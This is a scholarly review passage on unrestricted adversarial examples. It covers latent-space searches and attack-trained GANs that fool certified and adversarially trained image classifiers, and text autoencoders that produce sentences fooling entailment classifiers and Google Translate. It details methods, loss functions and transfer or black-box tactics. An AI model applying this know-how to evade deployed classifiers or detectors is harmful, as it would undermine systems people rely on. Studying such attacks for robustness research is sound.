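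The variable τ has one entry per pixel value, and the search adjusts it together with z. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the noise changes no value by more than ε_attack. An ordinary perturbation attack is the special case in which a list of test images replaces the decoder, the choice of image is fixed, and the search adjusts only the noise. Song and colleagues reason that small noise preserves the true label. They limited the noise to 0.03 for colour photographs but allowed 0.3 for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues used an automated search to alter digits within the same 0.3 bound, and people gave 21% of them a different label.

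The label term is meant to guard against drawing the wrong digit, but the published settings give it a weight of zero in every MNIST attack. The auxiliary classifier therefore helped to train the decoder but played no part in the search. Whether those digits match their labels depends on how the decoder responds to y and on the penalty for leaving the neighbourhood of z⁰. For house numbers and faces, the label term's weight, λ₂, was 100. Song and colleagues give no results for those datasets without the term, so its contribution there is unknown.

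### Ten thousand digits against two certified classifiers

The first experiment used two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an image up to a given size, here 0.1 per pixel value, can make the classifier misclassify it. For the Kolter and Wong classifier, certificates covered 94.2% of test digits, so attacks within that bound could succeed on at most 5.8% of them. The limit for the other classifier was 35%.

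Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted images for each digit against each classifier, without noise, and had five crowd workers label every image. The algorithm only returns images that f misclassifies, so their "success rate" is the share of images that a majority of workers labeled as the requested digit, which is the same as the validity rate. It was 86.6% against Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's classifier and 88.8% against Kolter and Wong's.

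The digit 1 did much worse, at 48.3% and 57.3%, while the other nine digits averaged 91% and 92%. Song and colleagues do not explain the gap. One likely reason is that a plain vertical stroke can't change much and still be a 1, so an image that a classifier gets wrong often no longer looks like a 1. The decoder may have made this worse if it left out 1s with serifs, as the AC-GAN of Shu and colleagues did.

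The percentages also depend on the majority rule. The five workers agreed unanimously on only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset, with faces at the top of that range. Brown and colleagues required unanimity for their contest. Under that rule, at least 45% of the images would not count, even if every unanimous vote were for the intended class.

### Why the certificates still hold

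None of this refutes a certificate. A certificate for a test digit x covers the images within 0.1 of x, and a newly drawn digit can lie far from every digit that has one. Song and colleagues point out that they consider a different threat model and have not broken the defence. One could compute a certificate at the new image, but it would only establish that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood, even if that answer is wrong.

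Their results nevertheless place the 88.8% beside the limit of 5.8%, although the two percentages measure different things. The 5.8% is the maximum share of test digits that an attacker could turn into errors. The 88.8% is a share of the images left after the algorithm has discarded every failed start, so it could have been the same even if the search had needed a thousand starts for each image. A conference reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues called the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked for a clearer warning. The experiment does show that the certified classifiers make mistakes on digits that most people can read, and that gradient steps in z find such digits.

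### Can people spot the generated digits?

An attacker could also defeat a certificate by altering a real digit by more than the certified amount. To compare this approach with their own attack, Song and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step behind the panda example many times within a bound. They raised the bound until PGD succeeded about as often as their attack. PGD reached a success rate of 86.0% with a bound of 0.31 against Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's defense, and 83.5% with a bound of 0.2 against Kolter and Wong's. Workers then saw an attack image next to an ordinary MNIST digit and had to pick out the artificial one, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

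For attacks on the first classifier, workers identified the PGD image in 92.9% of pairs and the generated one in 76.8%. For attacks on the second, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated digits were harder to spot in both cases, but workers still identified them about three-quarters of the time.

A reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper doubted that the test was fair. Large perturbations on MNIST mostly make the plain background fuzzy, which is easy to notice even when the digit looks the same. The same changes might be less visible on photographs with busy backgrounds, such as CIFAR-10's. The reviewer also thought some of the generated digits looked distorted. The comparison favours the decoder on MNIST, but MNIST's plain backgrounds probably account for part of its advantage.

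### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

The second set of experiments attacked classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means that their training data included images altered by an attack. Song and colleagues now chose the wrong class in advance and produced 100 images for each pair of requested and wrong classes. Besides MNIST, they now used SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA, which contains celebrity faces that they sorted by gender. The two right-hand columns again give the share of images that people gave the intended label. All figures are percentages.

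| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Generated, no noise | Generated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The PGD column is only a rough reference, because those attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes, but it does show that the SVHN classifier was not very robust. Noise of up to 0.3 barely changed the MNIST figure, so it did little damage to the labels there. With thousands of images, the gain on SVHN is too large to be due to chance. The drop on CelebA might be due to chance, since its two classes give only two pairs and about 200 images.

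Song and colleagues trained the decoder on every available image, including the test sets, because they assumed an attacker could collect many pictures. They trained the classifiers on the training sets alone. For SVHN, the decoder had about 630,000 images and the classifier had 73,257. Some of the errors may therefore involve styles of digit that only the decoder had seen. A real attacker could exploit such errors too, but training the classifier on more data might remove them.

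### Most of the errors do not transfer

Song and colleagues then took the digits made against the adversarially trained MNIST classifier, kept those that people had confirmed, and ran other classifiers on them. These are the percentages that each classifier got right:

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated, no noise | Generated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
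| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

The attacked classifier got all of these digits wrong, but a network with the same architecture and ordinary training got 95.1% of the noise-free ones right. This is good evidence that the digits are legible, and it suggests that most of the errors are specific to the attacked classifier. An attacker without access to f could not rely on these errors. A defender could also catch many of these images by running a second, differently trained classifier and looking for disagreement.

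Adding noise made the transferred attacks much more effective against four of the five classifiers. The accuracy of the Kolter and Wong classifier fell to 63.0%, 35.2 points below its accuracy on ordinary digits. But noise of up to 0.3 is a large perturbation, three times the size that the certificates covered, so the improvement comes more from the noise than from the search through z.

### Why a short move in z can be enough

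To explain why the search succeeds, Song and colleagues adapt the argument for the panda example. Suppose that f chooses between two classes according to whether a score s is positive or negative. If the decoder and the score together behave almost linearly near z⁰, then

s(g(z, y)) ≈ w · z + b,

where w holds one weight for each latent number. As with pixels, moving each of the k latent numbers by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εak, where a is the average size of the weights. If that carries the score across zero, f changes its answer.

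In the panda example, about 150,000 pixel values contributed to the sum. A latent vector has far fewer entries, such as the 64 in the digit decoder of Zhao and colleagues, so moving each entry by 0.1 changes the score by only 6.4a. For such a short move to change the classification, a must be fairly large. This is plausible because changing one entry can tilt or thicken a whole stroke, which changes many pixels at once.

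The argument explains why f's prediction changes but assumes that the true label stays y, since it relies on a perfect decoder that generates an image of class y for every z. Song and colleagues analyze imperfect decoders separately, under strong assumptions. The linear approximation also gets worse as z moves away from z⁰, so the algorithm takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

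### What later work replaced

Later researchers kept the basic scheme and replaced the decoder, the gradient search or the inverter. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used the same genetic algorithm to search the latent spaces of three kinds of generator. The algorithm mutates and recombines a population of latent vectors and keeps those closest to causing an error. Two people labelled each misclassified image, and it counted as valid only if both assigned it to one of the dataset's classes. With the larger of two mutation steps, 42 of the 96 misclassified MNIST digits from a conditional GAN were valid and kept their label, compared with 12 of 87 from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion had the higher share, with 37 of 87 compared with 5 of 69 for the GAN.

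The GAN's 44% on MNIST is about half of what Song and colleagues reported. Part of the difference probably comes from excluding every image in which either person saw no digit. The search also limited the range of each latent number but did not penalize moving away from the starting point. Newer image generators outperform Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its results are best read as a minimum for what diffusion models can do on photographs.

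*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) also evolves latent vectors for a conditional GAN. One of its two scoring rules rewards low confidence in every class. The other rewards a near tie between the two most probable classes and a low probability for the requested one. Based on the classifier's outputs, up to 35% of 1.5 million generated digits and up to 75% of the object images counted as attacks. Both rules steer the search towards images on which f is uncertain, and many of these may be ambiguous to people too.

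*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) again starts from real images but needs no specially trained inverter, because the encoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder already maps a photograph to a latent code. Gradient steps then change the code to fool a substitute classifier, in the hope that the decoded image also fools the real target. Attacks built on StyleGAN2, a GAN that usually covers a single subject such as faces, still have to invert the generator. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one such attack, which needs only the target's predicted labels and fewer than 20,000 queries. It is limited by errors in reconstructing the original photograph, a small latent space and the restriction to one subject.

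*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) describes a black-box search that needs far fewer queries. The search fits a statistical model that predicts from z how strongly f favours the chosen wrong class. It makes some queries near the predicted border of the region where f errs and others inside it, which yields a varied set of errors. With 650 queries for each pair of classes, it found misclassified images for all 20 pairs tried against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and for all 20 against an ImageNet one.

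Random sampling with the same budget also succeeded for 85% of the CIFAR-10 pairs and 55% of the ImageNet pairs, so such errors were not rare. The ImageNet classifier correctly labelled only 54.53% of ordinary photographs. Gibson and colleagues do not report having independent people check the labels, though some of their ImageNet pictures need checking. Among the images that f classified as goldfish, they noticed flower petals, feathers and parts of birds, along with the orange colouring and fin-like shapes of a goldfish.

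## Training the generator itself to produce misclassified images

An attacker can add the attack loss to the generator's training and adjust its weights until most of its outputs fool the attacked classifier f. Each new image then takes one forward pass through the generator, with no gradients and no further access to f, whereas searching a latent space takes hundreds of steps per image. The drawback is that this training, unlike latent search, changes the network that draws the requested class, so its images may no longer show that class.

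Some of these generators slightly alter an existing image, so the result can keep the original's label. Others start from noise and a requested class, so whether the label is correct depends on how well the generated image depicts that class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between generators of additive perturbations and generators of unrestricted examples.

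### Networks that alter an existing image

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained small networks that take a digit x and return an altered digit x′. For a chosen wrong class t, training minimises

β · L₂(x′, x) + L₂(f(x′), r(f(x), t)),

where L₂ measures the difference between two lists of numbers and f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities. The function r writes down the answer the attacker wants. It sets the probability of t to 1.5 times the highest one and rescales the list to add up to 1. If f gives a digit 80% for 3, 15% for 8 and 5% for 7, and t is 7, the desired answer is about 56% for 7, 37% for 3 and 7% for 8. Keeping the other classes in their original order is meant to keep the change to the image small. Training needs no labels, because f's own output supplies the starting list.

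The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the image. For a network that ended in transposed convolutions, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate from 66.6% to 91.4%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. Baluja and Fischer judged this from sample images and did not ask other people to label any. Their penalty also discourages large changes without capping them, so it cannot guarantee that an altered digit keeps its original label.

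AdvGAN adds a discriminator. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) train a generator G that takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). Its loss is

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c).

The first term rewards misclassification by f, the second rewards a sum x + G(x) that the discriminator classifies as real, and the third penalises perturbations larger than c. On MNIST, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.3, training with the full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator.

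Xiao and colleagues also showed 100 pairs of original and altered photographs to 50 crowd workers, who picked the altered one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about the rate expected from guessing. The workers did not label the photographs, but because each pixel value changed by at most 0.01, it is fairly safe to assume that the original labels still apply. That assumption is much less safe for the MNIST digits, where changes of up to 0.3 could alter the correct label.

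Both methods need a separate network for every wrong class. *CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) instead stores the classes in an embedding, a trainable table with one image-sized array of numbers per class. The generator receives the image, the arrays for its true class and the wrong class, and a heat map of the areas that matter most to a classifier. Training picks a new wrong class at random for each image, so one network learns all of them. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, the network and its table take up 222 megabytes, while a thousand separate networks would need about 30 gigabytes.

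CAG altered 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 1.44 seconds, and the classifier f assigned the chosen wrong class to 97.29% of them. The iterative attack PGD took almost 13 minutes and succeeded on 99.56%. The 1.44 seconds exclude training, which took 500 passes through the dataset. To match the size of CAG's perturbations, Phan and colleagues let PGD change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They did not have people check whether the altered images still fit their original labels.

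Bounding how much the generator can change an image helps preserve the image's true label, but it also weakens the attack. In a public contest to fool an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with changes of at most 0.3, AdvGAN reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 88.93%, fooling it on about 11% of digits. The generator has to drop the bound to do much better against such a classifier.

### The cheapest way to fool the classifier

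Suppose an attacker requests a 7 from a generator and wants the classifier f to label the image as 3. The surest way to get that label is to generate a 3. The label is then correct, but the attack loss falls just as it would for a real misclassification, and a discriminator that does not receive the requested label would accept the image too. The same conflict arises in generating sentences.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, therefore keep the ordinary loss of a conditional GAN and add a term for the attack. With x = g(z, y) and f(x)_c now standing for the score that f gives to class c, the untargeted term is

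f(x)_y − max_{c≠y} f(x)_c.

The term is the classifier f's score for the requested class minus its highest score for any other class. If the requested class is the digit 7, and f gives it a score of 9 and the next-highest class a score of 5, the term is 4. It becomes negative once another class scores higher than the requested one. For a targeted attack with target class t, the term is max_{c≠t} f(x)_c − f(x)_t, which becomes negative once t has the highest score.

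Simply adding this term to the ordinary loss ruined the training. To find out why, Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of the two losses at every step. When training started from random weights, the cosine of that angle moved towards −1, so the gradients pointed in almost opposite directions. For two random directions in a network of that size, the cosine would rarely be more than 0.001 from zero. A step that made the images more adversarial therefore made them less realistic or less like the requested class.

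Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, saw the conflict in the generated images. When the generator was trained to produce 1s and 7s that a classifier would label as 2s, spots grew at the top and bottom of the strokes, and the digits began to look like 2s.

### Keeping the requested digit

Tsai fixed this by having the attack loss count only the images in a batch that f has not yet assigned to the target class. The loss therefore stops pushing a 7 towards a 2 once f classifies it as a 2. The spots disappeared from the sample images.

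Dunn and colleagues use a smoother version. They pass each loss l through a function s, where s(l) is 2 + l for positive l and 1 + exp(l) otherwise, and minimise the product

s(l_ordinary) · s(l_attack).

If f classifies an image correctly by a margin of 3, s(l_attack) is 5. Reducing the margin to 0 lowers s(l_attack) to 2, but reducing it further to −3 lowers s(l_attack) only to about 1.05, and it can never fall below 1. Once an image fools f, nearly all the remaining gain comes from making the image more realistic. The ordinary loss is flattened in the same way, so neither term strongly influences training after it has reached a good value.

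Dunn and colleagues also train the GAN normally before they add the attack. A pretrained generator already draws realistic digits, and some adversarial digits are probably similar to these. Starting from this point, the gradients conflicted much less, but the attack still dominated after a while. The share of misclassified images rose to almost 100%, and the images became visibly unrealistic. To limit the attack, they apply the combined loss only at randomly chosen steps, with a probability of 0.1 that they call the attack rate. All other steps use the ordinary GAN loss, which makes the digits more realistic again. A higher attack rate makes f misclassify more images but makes the images less realistic.

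Another way to protect the label is to limit how far the generator moves from its original version. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, train a conditional GAN, copy its generator, and train only the copy to attack. Leaving out a small random noise term, the loss for a targeted attack is

α · H(f(g_attack(z, y)), t) + β · ‖g_original(z, y) − g_attack(z, y)‖₂,

where H is the cross-entropy, which is low when f gives class t a high probability. For each z and y, the original generator's output serves as a reference image. On MNIST, α was 2 and β was 1.

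Wang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the copy's images approaches the original distribution as this distance shrinks to zero. But at zero the two generators are identical, so there is no attack. A small distance also does not guarantee that an image keeps its intended label, since a small change can turn one digit into another. Dunn and colleagues object that the penalty keeps the generator's images close to its old ones but does not guarantee that any image stays within a known bound. This matters most against a classifier that is robust to small changes, because the attack must then change the image substantially, which the penalty discourages.

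Dunn and colleagues also use the discriminator to keep each image matched to its label. Their critic receives the requested class, and an auxiliary classifier has to predict it, so generating a 3 when a 7 was requested raises the ordinary loss even if the 3 looks perfect.

Yu, Song and Lu (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, loosen this check on purpose. When their generator produces a pullover that f should classify as a coat, the discriminator receives the image with the label "coat" in most training steps. At regular intervals, it receives the correct label for one step of ordinary training, which is meant to bring the image back to its class. In the other steps, the discriminator isn't trained to reject a coat generated in place of a pullover.

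This worked well for classes with similar outlines, such as pullovers and coats, and badly for pairs such as trousers and sneakers. A change of class is also hardest to notice when the outlines are similar, so the good results need more checking than the bad ones. Yu and colleagues got better images, judged by eye, from a version that generates a picture and a perturbation separately and adds them. In that version, the discriminator also evaluates the combined image under the label originally requested.

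### How many images kept their label

Dunn and colleagues tested their labels the most thoroughly. They tuned generators to attack Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST classifier, which Song and colleagues had attacked by latent search, and collected up to 200 misclassified digits for each pair of requested and wrong classes. For each pair, they gathered labels from 100 judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, mixing in digits with known labels to catch careless work. In the untargeted attack, 80% of the labels matched the requested class. The figure was 90% against an ordinary classifier without a certified defence.

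These percentages cover only images that had already fooled f, so they don't measure the share of all outputs that are valid adversarial examples. If half of a generator's outputs fooled f and 80% of those kept their label, 40% of all its outputs would be valid.

Digits from a GAN without attack training fooled the certified classifier far less often, and only 66% of those that did had the requested label. Attack training probably raised this percentage by producing more correctly drawn digits that f misclassifies. For example, if an ordinary GAN draws the wrong digit 10 times in 1,000 and f misclassifies another 20 correctly drawn digits, a third of the 30 apparent errors are the GAN's own mistakes. That share falls as attack training adds more digits that f misclassifies.

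Dunn and colleagues' 80% is close to the 88.8% that Song and colleagues reported for the same classifier. The real difference may be even smaller, because Song and colleagues took the majority vote of five workers for each image, whereas Dunn and colleagues seem to have counted single judgements, which include more mistakes. The tuned generators' digits were not especially realistic. Judges who had to pick the one generated digit out of ten missed it about half the time, but they would have missed it 90% of the time if the generated digits had been indistinguishable from real ones.

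The other papers offer much weaker evidence. Tsai's generator fooled the classifier from the MNIST contest with 64.2% of its digits, compared with 10.38% for the best PGD attack within the bound. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 61.9% and 52.94%. To support the MNIST labels, Tsai printed 100 randomly chosen digits for readers to inspect, but conceded that some generated images were unconvincing. Wang and colleagues fooled 16 MNIST classifiers with between 90.0% and 99.9% of their digits, but assumed that every digit matched the label requested. They also relied on sample images, and marked some of them as unrealistic.

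Dunn and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that shows how much such checks can matter. Sharif and colleagues trained a generator in a similar way, and 8.34% of the digits it produced fooled a robust MNIST classifier. After they removed the digits that people probably could not have read, 0.83% remained.

In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) looked for company logos that an object detector would mistake for traffic signs. They searched the latent space of an existing GAN that was trained on logos and took no label as input. The true label only has to be "not a traffic sign", which is easy to meet because a GAN trained only on logos will seldom draw a traffic sign, though some logos do resemble signs. They printed nine of the logos and photographed each from six positions to test whether the attack worked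 in the physical world. They judged the logos' appearance from sample pictures and did not ask anyone whether a logo looked like a sign.

### Cost, variety and dependence on one classifier

Training the generator is worthwhile when the attacker wants many images. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 digits in 0.2 seconds, while the search by Song and colleagues took at least two and a half minutes. Dunn and colleagues report that their method is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the search, which takes 100 to 500 steps per image, each requiring a forward and backward pass through both the decoder and the classifier.

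Neither comparison includes the computation used for attack training. Dunn and colleagues tuned an MNIST generator for 45,000 steps of 100 images each, a total of 4.5 million images. The same computation would be enough for roughly 9,000 to 45,000 searches, so an attacker who needs only a few hundred digits would use less computation by searching.

Large pretrained generators may need much less tuning. Dunn and colleagues tuned BigGAN, an image generator for the thousand ImageNet classes, and within 40 steps over 99% of its images fooled an ImageNet classifier. Targeted attacks were harder, typically taking around 100 steps before the classifier gave more than 10% of the images the chosen wrong label. The Inception Score, which measures how clear and varied images are, typically fell from 70 to 12. Nobody checked the labels of these images, and after such a drop many may not have shown their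 class clearly.

There is less evidence on how varied the images are. A latent search can only find images that the frozen decoder already produces, whereas attack training can change the generator to produce new ones. But training can also push many latent vectors towards the same successful attack. AT-GAN's distance penalty should reduce this problem, because it ties each output to a different reference image. Even after tuning, some misclassifications did not occur. Dunn and colleagues got no digit that they had requested as a 0 and that f classified as a 1.

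They found indirect evidence of variety by retraining a classifier on 80,000 generated digits at a time. Each time, they tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained generator against the new classifier, and it still learned to fool the classifier after 30 rounds. The same kind of defence quickly stopped the latent search by Song and colleagues, whose decoder stayed fixed. No one labelled the tuned generators' digits from the later rounds, so some of the continued success may come from wrongly drawn digits.

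The generator's close fit to the classifier f is a weakness when f changes. Tsai notes that an attacker has to retrain the generator for every new target class and every time the defender updates the model. A latent search needs no retraining, so Kotuliak and colleagues could use one logo GAN against three detectors. Within 2,000 steps, their search succeeded in 67%, 76% and 5% of attempts.

Images from trained generators do not transfer reliably to other classifiers either. Baluja and Fischer's altered digits made the attacked classifier give the chosen wrong answer 82.5% of the time, but a classifier with the same architecture and different starting weights gave it only 15.7% of the time. Wiyatno and colleagues note that training against several classifiers at once helps. When CAG's training included an extra step that randomly deleted parts of the perturbation, its images fooled five other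 CIFAR-10 classifiers 89% of the time on average, compared with 38% for PGD.

Transfer rates for the generators that Dunn and colleagues tuned ranged from 1.3% to 67.8%, and the highest all came from one weak classifier that nearly all the attacks fooled about half the time or more. The digits made against Kolter and Wong's classifier fooled the other five between 9.0% and 60.7% of the time. People disagreed with the requested label for about a fifth of the digits in that attack, so some of the apparent transfer is probably due to classifiers correctly reading a wrongly drawn digit.

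An attacker who can only query f can train a copy of it and attack the copy. Xiao and colleagues first trained the copy on f's outputs for ordinary images. Adversarial images made against this copy fooled the real CIFAR-10 classifiers 10.3% and 13.3% of the time. When the researchers kept updating the copy with f's outputs for AdvGAN's latest images, the rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8%.

### Trained generators in 2025 and 2026

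Networks that alter an existing input are still in use. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) lists several recent ones, including GE-AdvGAN from 2024 and a 2025 generator that uses features from a vision transformer. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) train a network once, then apply it to each new image in a single pass. They find that such attacks can achieve a high success rate with little loss of image quality.

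*GENADA* (2026) applies the idea to time series (sequences of measurements) and needs less access to f. A slow attack with many gradient steps first produces a set of adversarial examples. A generator then learns to imitate them in one pass, without further gradients from f.

Generators that start from noise and a label have also been used on data other than images. Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, adapted AT-GAN to a system that identifies nine people by the movement of 13 joints. They first presented this work in 2023, so the 2026 publication date does not show that AT-GAN is still current.

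## Writing adversarial sentences with word-level language models

Training an image generator against a classifier f relies on gradients passed back from f's output through the pixels to the generator's weights. A text generator has to choose each word from a vocabulary, and this discrete choice has no useful gradient to pass back. Labels are also more fragile in text, where changing a single word can reverse the correct label.

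### Getting a gradient through the choice of a word

A word-level decoder computes its probabilities from a score for each word. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the decoder picks the word with the highest score. Raising the second score from 1 to 1.5 changes neither the word nor f's output, so the gradient is zero. Raising it above 2 makes the decoder pick the second word instead, and f's output jumps. In both cases, the attacker can't use the gradient to decide which scores to change.

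An attacker could instead sample many sentences and make the words in successful ones more probable. This method, known as REINFORCE, needs no gradient from f and is correct on average, but its estimates are very noisy, and the noise grows with the number of possible choices. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the hard choice with a weighted blend of all the words. Word i gets the weight

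yᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where sᵢ is its score, gᵢ is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property: picking the word with the highest sᵢ + gᵢ is the same as drawing a word at random according to the decoder's probabilities. With the noise set aside, the three words get these weights:

| Score | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
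|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.000000002 |

Text classifiers look up a vector for each word, so the attacker can give the classifier f the weighted average of the three vectors. At a temperature of 1, no real text contains this average, but at 0.1 it is nearly the vector of the first word.

A low temperature therefore gives f more realistic input, but it makes the gradients mostly tiny and occasionally very large. Raising the top score by 0.01 adds about 0.002 to its weight at a temperature of 1 but only about 0.000005 at 0.1, which is close to the zero gradient of a hard choice. When two words are nearly tied, however, the weights react ten times as strongly at 0.1 as at 1. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also describe a "straight-through" variant, which passes on only the most heavily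 weighted word but computes the gradient as if it had passed on the blend.

In their tests on images of digits, a model with 20 hidden variables, each with ten options, reached a loss of 101.5 with the blend and 110.6 with REINFORCE. This is only indirect evidence for text, because a sentence decoder chooses from thousands of words at every step. An attacker also has to check the finished sentence, because f may misclassify a blend but classify the actual words correctly.

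### A decoder that writes from z

A recurrent decoder generates a sentence from left to right, storing information about the words so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. In a conditional version, a layer combines the latent vector z with the class embedding to produce the first hidden state. The first input is a start marker. At each step, the network updates its hidden state, scores every word in the vocabulary and selects one, which becomes the next input. Generation ends when the network selects an end marker.

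During training, the decoder has to reproduce a real sentence, and at each step it receives the real previous word instead of its own choice. This makes training easier but does little to make the decoder use z. After "a bag of", for example, it can predict "popcorn" from the preceding words alone.

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) found that nearly all of their sentence autoencoders stopped using the latent variable z. The KL term in the loss penalises the encoder for storing information in z. Early in training, z is noisy and helps the decoder little, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is for the encoder to store nothing. The KL term then falls to zero, which is why researchers call the problem KL vanishing. After that, the decoder has nothing to learn from z, and the encoder gets almost no gradient that would make z informative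 again.

A decoder like this is nearly useless to an attacker if it chooses its words by beam search. Beam search is deterministic and keeps only a handful of the most probable partial sentences at each step, so all the variety must come from z and the class. If z has no effect, the decoder writes the same review every time someone requests a favourable one.

Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the encoder can at first store information without penalty. Word dropout replaces some of the previous words with an "unknown" marker, which makes the previous words less useful for predicting the next one.

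Even with both remedies, the decoder used z only a little. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the autoencoder had a loss of 101, of which the KL term made up 2. A plain language model without z had a loss of 100. When Bowman and colleagues hid all the previous words, the KL term rose to 15 and the autoencoder had a lower loss than the plain model, 125 compared with 135, but both models were much worse at predicting text than before. A decoder that depends heavily on z gives an attacker more to search, but its sentences are likely to be worse.

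The KL term is still useful because, without it, the points between two encoded sentences often decode to nonsense. An ordinary autoencoder, for example, decoded the point halfway between a sentence about buying groceries and one about horses as "horses are to buy any groceries". A search through that latent space would soon reach points that don't decode to readable English.

### Searching for sentences near a given one

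Zhao and colleagues avoided the gradient problem by using the same search they used on digits, which needs only f's predictions. They still needed a continuous space to search, so they built one with an adversarially regularised autoencoder. Its encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and a recurrent decoder turns the code back into a sentence. A generator turns a random z of 100 numbers into a code, and a critic compares such codes with those of real sentences. The generator and critic are trained against each other using only codes, so no gradient has to pass through a word. An inverter maps each code back to z. The search starts at the z of a given sentence and works outwards, trying 100 random vectors in each ring.

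They tested this on textual entailment, the task of classifying whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The sentences came from SNLI, a set of 570,000 human-labelled pairs. The search changed only the hypothesis, and the decoder received neither the premise nor the label, so the method did not ensure that the relation between the two sentences stayed the same.

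The published examples show the consequences. One premise is "The man walks among the large trees", and the original hypothesis, "The man is lost in the woods", is neutral. The search produced three new hypotheses, one for each classifier it attacked:

- "The man is crying in the woods" is still neutral, since a man among trees may or may not be crying. The classifier switched to contradiction, which is wrong, so this is a proper adversarial example.
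- "The man is lost in a bed" also made a classifier switch from neutral to contradiction. But a man who is walking among trees is not in a bed, so the new answer is probably right.
- "The man is lost at the woods" is clumsy but still neutral. According to the published table, the classifier changed its answer from contradiction to neutral, so the attack corrected a mistake. This may be a misprint, because Zhao and colleagues write that all the classifiers got the original right.

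Another premise describes a man grilling, and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it. Two classifiers switched to predicting entailment, which is clearly wrong, after the search changed this hypothesis to "The man is walking by the dog" and "The person is walking a dog". For the third hypothesis, "A man is winning a race", the strongest classifier predicted neutral. That is an error if the premise and hypothesis describe the same man, but a reader could reasonably assume that they don't.

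Changing the answer of the strongest classifier (89.04% accuracy on test pairs) required moving an average of 0.26 in latent space, compared with 0.12 for the weakest (62.04%). More accurate digit classifiers also required larger moves. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses per question, people judged 81% of the sentences made against the middle classifier similar to the original and 86% grammatical. For the strongest classifier, the figures were 58% and 78%. Participants were not asked whether the original label still applied to the new sentences.

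Sentences that are close together in latent space can have surprisingly different meanings. Zhao and colleagues' list of neighbours for "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" includes a sentence about an acoustic guitar, one about an accordion and "A man is playing with an elephant".

### Errors that need no label

Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google Translate as it was in October 2017. A translation has no class label, so they wrote small tests, called probing functions, and searched for English sentences whose German translations satisfied them. The simplest test was whether the translation contained the German word "stehen" ("stand"). The search changed "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" to "A man and woman stand on the bench", whose translation contains "stehen". That translation is correct, and they acknowledge that such examples reveal no weakness.

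A second test looked for English sentences with two particular verbs, only one of which remained in the German translation. The search changed "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" to "People sitting in a living room eating". Google Translate merged "eating" into the noun "Wohnzimmeressen", roughly "living-room meal", so the German sentence described people sitting in a meal. In another case, the translation turned a woman cooking while "dressed for a wedding" into a woman cooking for a wedding.

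These are real errors even if the search changed the original sentence's meaning, because the test compares each new sentence with its own translation. With a classifier of film reviews, somebody has to decide whether the new review is favourable. Some of the new sentences were odd English, such as "A man is laughing walking down the ground", which makes a poor translation less surprising.

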